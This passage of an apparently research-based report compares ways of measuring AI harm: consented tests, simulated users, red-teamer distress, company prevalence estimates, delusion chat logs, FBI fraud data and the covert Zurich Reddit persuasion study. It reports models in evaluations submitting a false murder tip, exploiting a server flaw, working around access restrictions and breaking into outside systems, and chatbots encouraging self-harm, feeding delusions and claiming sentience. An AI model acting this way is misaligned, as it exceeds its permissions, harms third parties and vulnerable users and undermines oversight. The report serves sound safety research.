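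Tests with stand-ins could overestimate or underestimate the danger a model poses. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women, explains that people use role-play and fiction to get harmful content past safeguards that would block a direct request. A model that treats a test as fiction may therefore look more dangerous than it is with plain requests, while one that has learned to be careful whenever a prompt resembles a safety test may look safer than it is.

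The less dramatic prompts sent to Grok are better evidence because someone could easily send them in earnest. In one, a reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini, adding that they had not asked her permission, and Grok produced it. Testers can check whether a model is reacting to signs of a test by sending the same request in several forms, including some that give no hint of one.

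### What happens after other people see the image

The reporters had the reassurance of knowing who had requested the pictures and why, but Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, did not. Vicens and Satter report in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women* that she posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day, among the notifications of likes, she saw that other users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini.

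An image of this kind can also be a reprisal. The British lawmaker Jess Asato says someone used Grok to make fake bikini pictures of her after she criticised deepfake pornography, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). If she is right, part of the injury is the message that speaking out will be punished, which is absent when a colleague makes the same picture for a test.

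The danger also depends on who sees the picture. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed a worker at Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of abuse, who described a woman from a community where relatives might use a bikini picture to justify violence. The woman had spoken of the "possibility that a picture of me can kill me". A tester who grades images by how much skin they show would rate a bikini picture as fairly mild, but for this woman it could be more dangerous than an explicit picture would be for someone else.

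A more ambitious consented test could not easily fill this gap. Suppose a volunteer let researchers send an altered picture of her to everyone she knows. If the researchers told the recipients that the picture was fake and part of a study, the recipients would not react as they would to a real leak. Deceiving them would mean experimenting on people who had not agreed to take part. Some of those people might also pass the picture on before the debriefing, and the volunteer could not undo that by withdrawing from the study.

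A short test can also miss how long the harm lasts. The reporters' test took two weeks, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still available on the platform. A woman who finds a picture of herself in January may still be wondering in June who has seen it.

### Harassment of a simulated victim

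Harassment usually consists of many acts, so a single picture or reply represents it poorly. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate repeated harassment by having one language model harass another for up to ten turns. They based the conversations on real abusive posts from Instagram and Twitter, and used a third model to classify whether each message was harassment and of what kind.

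Given only a harasser's role and a goal, Llama 3.1 8B produced harassment in 64% of attempts and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 39%. Several ways of weakening the models' safeguards raised the rate, in some cases above 95%. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the timing of the abuse differed. In the researchers' turn-by-turn comparisons, Llama's insults became less common as a conversation went on, unless the researchers had retrained it on abusive text, while Gemini's became more common.

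The simulated victim makes the harasser's messages more realistic by giving the harasser something to respond to, but it is not evidence about real victims. Padhi and colleagues describe the simulated victims' appeasement and deflection as resembling the ways people avoid conflict. In some runs, however, they had instructed the victim model to think about avoidance and appeasement, so the resemblance in those runs is partly a result of the instructions.

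Severity was also the hardest thing for the automated judge to assess. Another judge model rated the benchmark's synthetic conversations on a scale from −2 to 2. It gave them about 1.9 for resembling harassment on social media but between 0 and 0.8 for severity. Human raters generally considered them more severe. Because the conversations were synthetic, there was no victim to ask how severe the harassment was.

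McGlynn and colleagues describe a kind of abuse that ten turns would not capture even if every message were realistic. It builds up gradually within a relationship, and each step may look harmless on its own. A man might ask a chatbot where his former partner works, then what route she usually takes home, then how to find out whom she meets. A judge that scores messages one at a time could pass the answer to each question, although together the answers would help him stalk her.

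Coercive control is even harder to simulate. In England and Wales, the criminal offence requires repeated or continuous behaviour towards someone with a personal connection to the offender, and a serious effect on the victim. That effect can be distress that disrupts her daily life, for instance by changing how she socialises, but a simulated victim has no friends to stop seeing. She also loses nothing when the conversation ends, whereas McGlynn and colleagues note that women face the greatest risk of homicide and serious injury when they try to leave an abusive partner.

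Online abuse may also continue offline. McGlynn and colleagues cite a UN study in which over 40% of women public figures reported offline harm linked to violence that had begun online. The Suzy Lamplugh Trust, which supports victims of stalking, said that every report to its helpline involved the same overlap. People who call a helpline probably have worse experiences than those who don't, so this does not mean that all online harassment spreads offline. But a text-only benchmark cannot represent the cases that do.

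McGlynn and colleagues did not interview victims either, because they judged their five months too short to do so safely. They relied instead on published testimony and 15 interviews with specialists, including people from support services. Their account of how abuse works is therefore partly second-hand, but it is still better evidence on that question than the benchmark because it ultimately comes from people who were abused.

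### Distress among people who test AI for a living

Most professional red-teamers play the abuser. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among them. A tester might write as a white supremacist for hours to find out whether a model will help. She knows she is talking to a machine and that the purpose is to protect people, but she may still feel she has done something wrong.

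An experiment on obedience makes this more plausible. In a 2006 study that Pendse and colleagues describe, Slater and colleagues asked people to give electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew she was not real, yet they showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to what red-teamers do.

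Some testers don't find the work distressing. Pendse and colleagues note that testers in an Anthropic study felt positive about it. Interviews and press accounts show that red-teaming can cause distress but not how often it does, and people who have suffered may be more willing to talk about their experience. Testers also have to read different material, and someone trying to get bad tax advice from a chatbot is unlikely to be distressed by it.

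Larger surveys exist for content moderators, who review disturbing posts but do not have to provoke them. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which 93% had moderate to severe distress. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which used clinical interviews, suggests that moderation may put some workers at higher risk. It did not assess them before they started the job, so they may already have been more distressed than other people.

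This evidence counts against the idea that consent makes a simulation harmless. But it does not show that testers can stand in for victims, because the two groups may be distressed by different things. A tester may be ashamed of what she wrote, while a victim may be afraid of what someone will do next. A company cannot estimate victims' fear by surveying testers, even if both groups score the same on a distress scale.

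Consent also doesn't guarantee the support that helped protect the Korean volunteers. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with red-teamers, most companies offered no formal psychological support, and team members relied on one another or kept quiet. One tester said managers had moved women onto tests involving AI pornography because they thought the work could damage men's health. According to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), crowdworkers, who do such jobs online and are paid per task, are less likely than employees to have access to mental health support and have little recourse if the work harms them.

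## Records of real use and accounts of real victims

Some evidence about harm from AI comes from events that no researcher arranged. AI companies scan conversations for signs that users are in crisis, people who believe a chatbot harmed them hand over their chat logs, and fraud victims complain to the FBI. These records document the kinds of severe harm that ethical tests have to avoid. But the people in them are not a random sample, and nobody knows what would have happened to them without AI.

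### What companies count in ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users at the time, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two figures into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

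In the harm chain, these estimates measure the number of people exposed. They show that many real users resemble the suicidal and psychotic users whom researchers simulate, but not that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT, and some may have felt better after talking to it.

Small detection errors can also change the estimates a great deal. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose an automated detector flags 0.15% of users and catches 80% of those who are planning suicide. If it flags no one else, the true share is about 0.19%, or 1.5 million of 800 million users. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000. An outsider would need to know the detector's error rates to choose between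 these estimates.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the AI, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk was false belief, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These rates cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count people per week. If 1,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week and two of them each mention suicide once, the rate is 0.2% of users but only 0.01% of conversations.

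Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over months. But some users described the consequences themselves. Some had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could not take the messages back, and they had no debriefing of the kind that can follow a simulation.

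Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. Researchers who test chatbots on volunteers and ask only whether the conversation was helpful could therefore give the most harmful chatbot the best marks.

### Chat logs from people who became deluded

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had a far smaller sample but could follow people over time. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such users. The researchers defined 28 labels, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot implying that it was sentient, and used a version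 of Google's Gemini 3 to apply them to the messages.

The most obvious difference from a consented test is that the contact lasted much longer. For the 11 people whose messages had dates, the logs covered between 346 and 1,006 days. One person and the chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages in 583 days, or about 208 a day. These periods include ordinary use before anything went wrong, and the researchers describe some participants as deluded for weeks. The volunteers in the romance-baiting trial texted their chat partners for seven days.

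The median conversation had 14 messages, though the longest had 5,067. A full-length SIM-VAIL conversation with a simulated user has 20 messages, or ten turns, so it is not unrealistically short for one sitting. But a test of that length leaves out what happens when the user comes back the next day. One participant, for example, asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into many new conversations and kept revising it.

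Why the conversations escalated is less clear. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express some within the next three messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already spending hours with a chatbot may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations. Conversations also did not simply get longer over time. Of the 14 people who supplied more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their history.

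One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. This case suggests that knowing a story is invented might not protect everyone for months, even if it may protect a tester for an afternoon.

The logs include crises that no researcher could have allowed to continue. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The paper gives two figures, 33% and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts about others. The 17% figure may be an error, because it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

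Some of these people had friends or relatives they could have called, but the chatbot undermined what others told them. One user showed it articles and accounts from personal contacts as evidence against its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others were trying to suppress. A volunteer in a study would probably believe a researcher who interrupted to explain that the conversation was a test, but this user had already received an explanation of that kind and still believed the chatbot.

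The automated labels contained many errors. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, Gemini had applied the label in 49, and the researchers agreed with only 19 of those. Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had marked as expressing violent thoughts, and they confirmed 82. A company scanning the messages of hundreds of millions of people can check only a small fraction by hand.

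Three participants supplied 57% of the messages, so percentages for the whole collection may reflect those few people more than the group. The logs mostly come from older models, usually GPT-4o where the researchers could identify the chatbot.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who say they are victims of online crime. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints that year, and Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion. HSToday says the older group's losses rose 37% from 2024, but the 37% probably refers to something else, because $7.7 billion is about 57% more than the $4.9 billion that Heiding and Lermen cite for 2024.

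The 2025 report was the center's first with a separate section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the total for people of all ages as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. These are 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses, but they are not a reliable estimate of AI's contribution. The FBI warned that the numbers could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Someone who gets a fluent email that claims to be from their bank has no way of knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The numbers could also be too high if some people mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in a fake AI company.

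The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which can take a person's savings with or without AI, made up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles what a victim loses. To measure AI's effect, an analyst would need to know what the same scammers would have stolen without it.

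The phishing trials produced clicks but no losses. The FBI's data consist largely of losses, with little information about how they happened. Researchers can't tell from a total of $7.7 billion how long each scammer spent winning a victim's trust, or whether he persuaded her to stop talking to her friends. They learn this by interviewing victims. Complaint data are also likely to miss the victims who feel most ashamed, because a woman who can't bring herself to tell her children that she sent a scammer her pension may not tell the FBI either.

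### An evaluation that reached the police

A test can also affect outsiders it was not supposed to involve. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The models submitted forms they should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

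In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a site where people can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip that the model submitted, which began "I may have information regarding this case". The tip also included a supposed memory of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

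Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The department learned about it only when Anthropic contacted them on October 7, 81 days later. Police criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic says the cases it identified had minimal impact on the world, and that seems right for this one. But the impact was limited because of how the website handled spam, which the testers had not arranged. If a detective had followed up the tip and told the murdered person's family about a possible witness, the family could not have withdrawn from a test they didn't know about. An explanation 81 days later would have been a kind of debriefing, but it could itself have been painful.

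Cybersecurity tests have also affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

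These incidents show that the models can behave this way outside an artificial setting. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour, because the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's released models, and few people ask a chatbot to do random things on random websites. The record also includes only the incidents that someone found. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents. The company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

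### What records of real harm cannot show

In 18 of the 19 delusion logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The logs can't show how dangerous such claims are, because Moore and colleagues excluded any that lacked signs of delusion. Suppose that 100 of a million users become deluded, and that all 100 have seen a chatbot claim to be sentient. Their logs would look the same whether 900 or 99,900 other users had also seen such a claim, but 10% of the people who saw one would be deluded in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

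A large sample of ordinary conversations includes people who came to no harm, but it still may not reveal causes. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved worse, but different people may also have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model. Randomly assigning volunteers to an old or a new model could isolate the model's effect, at least for harms mild enough to test.

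People also select themselves into these records. Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers for a study of whether chatbots can unintentionally cause harm. Someone who still believes that her chatbot is a goddess has little reason to respond, so the sample probably favours people who have recovered enough to recognise what happened, or whose relatives recognised it. Their delusions may have been milder than average, since they recovered, or more severe, since something made them or their families seek help. This bias has no obvious direction, unlike the bias from the missing safeguards of a real interrogation, so researchers cannot treat the logs as either a best case or a worst case.

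Under-reporting affects totals more obviously, but it can also make averages misleading. If 1,000 people fall for scams and those who lose a lot are much more likely to complain, the average loss among complainants will probably be higher than the average among all 1,000.

| Invented group | Victims | Loss each | Victims who complain | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large losses | 100 | $50,000 | 100 | $5,000,000 |
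| Small losses | 900 | $500 | 100 | $50,000 |
| All victims | 1,000 | $5,450 on average | 200 | $5,050,000 |

The reported total is only 7% below the true total of $5.45 million, even though four in five victims never complained. But the average reported loss is $25,250, nearly five times the true average. An analyst who took that average as the typical loss and multiplied it by a survey's estimate of the number of victims would greatly overestimate the damage. If shame had instead kept the victims who lost the most from complaining, she would underestimate it. She could not tell from the complaints alone which had happened.

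### The same chatbot in live use and in difficult tests

OpenAI published results from both live conversations and tests for its October 2025 update to GPT-5. For each of three problems, it estimated how much less often the updated chatbot's replies broke the company's guidelines in live use than the August version's did. It also scored both versions on more than 1,000 test conversations per problem, chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. The table converts the test scores into failure rates.

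| Problem | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in live failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Both the tests and the live estimates indicate that the chatbot improved on all three problems, most of all on emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, the size of the improvement is also similar in both, although the live figure includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. For psychosis and mania, the tests suggest that 11% of the earlier failures remained after the update, but the live estimate suggests that 35% did.

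The live estimate could be wrong even though it comes from real users, because errors in detecting failures could account for the whole difference between it and the test result. Suppose the true failure rate in live use fell from 10% to 1.1%, the same 89% drop as in the tests, and an automated judge wrongly marked 3% of good replies as failures. The measured rate would then fall from 12.7% to 4.1%, a drop of only 68%. The tests could also have exaggerated the improvement. If OpenAI chose some test conversations because the August version had done badly on them, almost any different version would have looked better, partly by chance.

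Human judgement also varies, so it does not settle the matter. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Measurements from tests and from live use also both rely on the company's own definition of a good reply. If its guidelines recommended a response that made some psychotic users worse, a chatbot could follow the guidelines more closely in both settings while doing more harm.

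As with the SIM-VAIL audit, the failure rates in these difficult tests do not represent average use, and OpenAI warns of this. For live use, OpenAI's announcement gives the percentage by which failures fell, but not how common they were before or after. The harm chain for these users therefore includes an estimate of how many people were exposed, but no usable failure rate and no measure of what happened to anyone afterwards.

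*DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to create 677 conversation histories. It tests how newer chatbots would reply to each history and compares their replies with the originals. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. Because real users wrote the messages, these failures cannot be blamed on a simulated user trying to provoke them. But each user's next message responds to the old chatbot's reply, so the test cannot show whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind.

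## Testing without full consent and correcting simulations with real data

Chat logs and fraud complaints come from real life but have no comparison group, while consented experiments have a comparison group but lack realism. A covert experiment, in which people do not know they are being tested, could offer both. Many employers already run something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails.

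### Phishing drills at work

Drills become more realistic when their designers are less kind to the people being tested. The newspaper company Tribune Publishing sent employees test phishing emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and wage cuts. A real scammer might well have chosen the same bait, but the drill caused public outrage and damaged employees' trust in the company.

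In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues describe that case and report a preregistered experiment on how people judge such drills. Each of 793 participants played a caseworker reviewing the plan for a drill at their company. The researchers varied whether employees had consented beforehand, whether the email promised money, and what would happen to anyone who clicked. Participants found the drill more acceptable if employees had consented, and less acceptable if clicking led to an interview or dismissal. According to the paper's introduction, promising money also lowered acceptance, though this finding is not in the abstract.

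The researchers also asked participants how likely they would be to click on purpose, knowing that the email was a drill. Earlier researchers had warned that resentful employees might do this in protest, which would distort the click rate. If an email fools four employees in 100 and two others click in protest, the click rate is 6% instead of 4%. None of the three factors had a statistically significant effect on this intention. But participants were only imagining a drill, and people whose own employer has just offered them a fake bonus may be angrier.

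Schwab and colleagues recommend that employers get informed consent first. This might reduce realism less than it seems to, since some employers announce their drills anyway, as TU Braunschweig did. The larger problem would be losing the people who refuse, as the bank experiment did. Consent also means less if employees are afraid to refuse their employer.

### What people do after they click

In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) studied 14 employees of a European university to learn how people feel and act when they receive a phishing email. The employees agreed to let her observe them by webcam at their usual desks but did not know the study was about phishing. During the observation, each received a phishing email that used a professor's name with the professor's permission. Distler then interviewed them about their thoughts and emotions.

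People were more likely to act insecurely if they had been expecting a request like the one in the email or felt they had to answer quickly. Colleagues helped some people detect the email, but those who fell for it told nobody. In a real attack, that silence could make the harm worse, because the security team wouldn't know to reset a stolen password.

The webcam may have affected this result. Some participants may have kept quiet out of embarrassment, while others may have assumed the researcher had already seen what happened. Fourteen people are also too few to estimate how often victims stay silent. Recruiting them took six weeks, even though the invitation reached about 70 people and offered €60 in vouchers for roughly two hours. Distler's design can reveal behaviour that click rates don't measure, but using it on thousands of people would be expensive.

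### The Reddit persuasion experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", or about 8 for every 100 comments. Users award deltas to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view.

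The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' preliminary finding, reported in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human posts.

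The experiment was more realistic than most persuasion studies, because users were defending opinions they had chosen to post and did not know they were arguing with an AI. But they had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so they may have been easier to persuade than other people. Awarding a delta also has no consequences for the user and doesn't show that the change of mind lasted. The AI could invent a life story to suit its argument, which an honest human commenter could not do, so its success may have depended on false testimony as well as good arguments.

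The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, but that is true only of some questions. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI and still measured large changes in belief. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was an AI. To learn how people respond to an AI they believe is human, researchers have to hide that it is an AI, but they can first ask people to consent to a study, as in the week-long friendship trial. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users.

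The forum's moderators complained that the researchers had broken the rule against AI-generated comments, impersonated people and manipulated users without asking. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants of risks even when the risks are low. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Individual consent could not have settled that question, because a loss of trust also affects people who never read any of the AI's comments.

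404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging", but that its advice was not binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values and that the researchers then went beyond what it had approved. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, saying that the study had produced important insights and that its risks were minimal. Reddit then made formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university later said that the researchers had chosen not to publish and that the committee planned stricter reviews.

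Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, said that users' reactions showed the experiment had caused harm. The published accounts do not show how much, because they include no measurements of users' distress before and after the experiment. Deltas measure persuasion, and researchers covertly studying anonymous users cannot easily find out whether an invented story about rape upset a survivor. The experiment therefore gave more realistic evidence of how people respond to AI, but almost no evidence of what they suffered.

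The AI's comments remain publicly available for research. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in them without exposing anyone to a new intervention. Its ethics statement suggests that future rules should require consultation with communities and disclosure of AI authorship, and ban impersonation in forums for debate.

### Rules for social challenge studies

In a medical challenge study, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or learn how a disease develops. In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception, misinformation or bots. They want researchers to justify the exposure and keep it as small as possible, as doctors do when they give volunteers a virus.

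They adopt four conditions from US regulations for waiving consent:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Researchers give people further information afterwards whenever appropriate.

If participants can't know about a study in advance, Sen and colleagues say researchers should also show an oversight board that no less harmful method would work, and limit how often people see the harmful material and how upsetting it is. Researchers should also get approval from the platform or its moderators, and prepare a debriefing that lets people withdraw their data where possible. The Zurich researchers did not ask the moderators, and there were less upsetting ways to test an argument than posing as a rape victim.

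Sen and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how researchers can measure a study's risks. Clifford and Sullivan asked people 18 survey questions about conspiracy theories and followed them for weeks. Taking the survey raised belief in the theories by 3%, a harm that researchers might otherwise have dismissed as negligible. The increase occurred mainly when people could only agree or disagree with a statement, and it mostly disappeared when each question also offered an alternative explanation.

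The medical comparison is weakest on consent. Volunteers in a vaccine trial know that doctors will infect them, receive a controlled dose and have medical care nearby. A Reddit user in a covert study has none of these protections. Sen and colleagues accept that the comparison is limited, and that withdrawal and debriefing may be impossible with anonymous users. But the volunteers' protections are a large part of why infecting them is acceptable, so the comparison gives much less support to a framework that permits exposure without them.

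The requirement to consider alternatives also has a loophole. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can nearly always use a simulation or existing data, so they ask whether the alternative would provide equally valid and realistic knowledge. Because a covert study will often be more realistic than a consented one, a researcher could use this test to justify almost any covert study, unless reviewers also ask whether the extra realism is worth the risk. The minimal-risk condition also rules out covert studies of severe harms, for which volunteers are least informative.

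### Keeping consent and adding realism

Researchers can make a test less obvious without dropping consent. Sen and colleagues mention broad consent, in which people agree in advance to a range of studies without learning the details. A volunteer might agree in January to receive unspecified tests during the year and get a fake message from her bank in September, when she has stopped thinking about the study. She would still have a right to withdraw, and researchers could debrief her, but her consent would be less informed. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may not understand what they are agreeing to even when they consent openly to manipulation by an algorithm.

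Detecting harms that build up gradually requires studying longer contact between people and AI. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most tests judge single replies, although a user may become dependent on a companion chatbot over months in which each reply looks harmless. They propose basing scenarios on what people actually use AI for, and measuring the effect on the person as well as the chatbot's words. For instance, researchers could use a validated scale of decision regret or record whether someone disclosed private information when the AI asked for it. They note that current platforms mainly support single sessions, so following people for months would require new and secure ways to track them.

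If experiments show that a chatbot behaviour reliably harms people, developers could test for it without more volunteers. This would make safety testing much cheaper, but it would work only if the behaviour predicts the harm. The manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted would have been a poor choice, because more cues did not mean more persuasion.

Ibrahim and colleagues also criticise tests that assume one universal user and call for more diverse participants. People from a group that a chatbot might harm could help choose the scenarios and decide what counts as harm, as the Korean graduates did when they attacked chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues see a role for simulated users in the case of groups at serious risk, such as young people or people with mental health problems, but caution that these simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups.

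Higher stakes are harder to arrange. A researcher could give volunteers $500 each and let an AI try to talk them out of it, but losing a recent gift is not like losing a pension. A payment that large could also tempt people who need money to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Sen and colleagues warn against such payments, and this ethical concern limits how realistic the stakes can be.

### Reporting the harm that a trial causes

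Even a trial designed to measure something else can reveal harm if researchers look for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to use or not use an AI system. Under the guideline on harm, before the trial starts, researchers should list the kinds of harm they will look for, such as over-reliance, loss of skill and psychological effects. They should measure these the same way in both groups and report how frequent, severe and long-lasting every harm was, even if the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

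Researchers following the guideline should also check whether more people drop out of one group than the other. In a hypothetical trial, for example, one group talks to a companion chatbot for a month while the other keeps a diary.

| Invented group | Started | Dropped out | Finished | Distressed among those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5 (5.3%) |
| Chatbot | 100 | 25 | 75 | 4 (5.3%) |

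Among people who finished, the chatbot looks as safe as the diary. But if the 20 additional people who left the chatbot group did so because they were upset by it, the chatbot distressed 24 of the 100 people who started. The right to withdraw protected them but also removed them from the results, so researchers would have to contact them to find out why they left.

Detecting rare harms requires very large trials. If none of 1,000 chatbot users suffers a serious crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 2.4 million of 800 million users. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has tested whether following them improves research. Their examples of harm mostly concern people who use AI for work or study, so researchers studying scams or harassment would need to add their own.

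### Two ways to correct a simulation

A cheaper approach is to keep the simulation and correct it with a small amount of human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In heuristic validation, researchers adjust the model or its instructions until its answers resemble people's in one setting, then assume they will in a related one too. In statistical calibration, they collect human answers to the question they are studying, measure the simulation's error and subtract it.

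Heuristic validation can help researchers choose what to test on people, but a good match between simulated and human results in one setting doesn't guarantee a good match in another. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A model may do well on a famous experiment because its training data included the results.

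Even a highly accurate simulation can produce wrong estimates if its errors follow a pattern. A simulation that overestimates how often older people fall for a scam and underestimates it for younger people will give a wrong estimate of the effect of age. In a test that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%.

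#### A worked example

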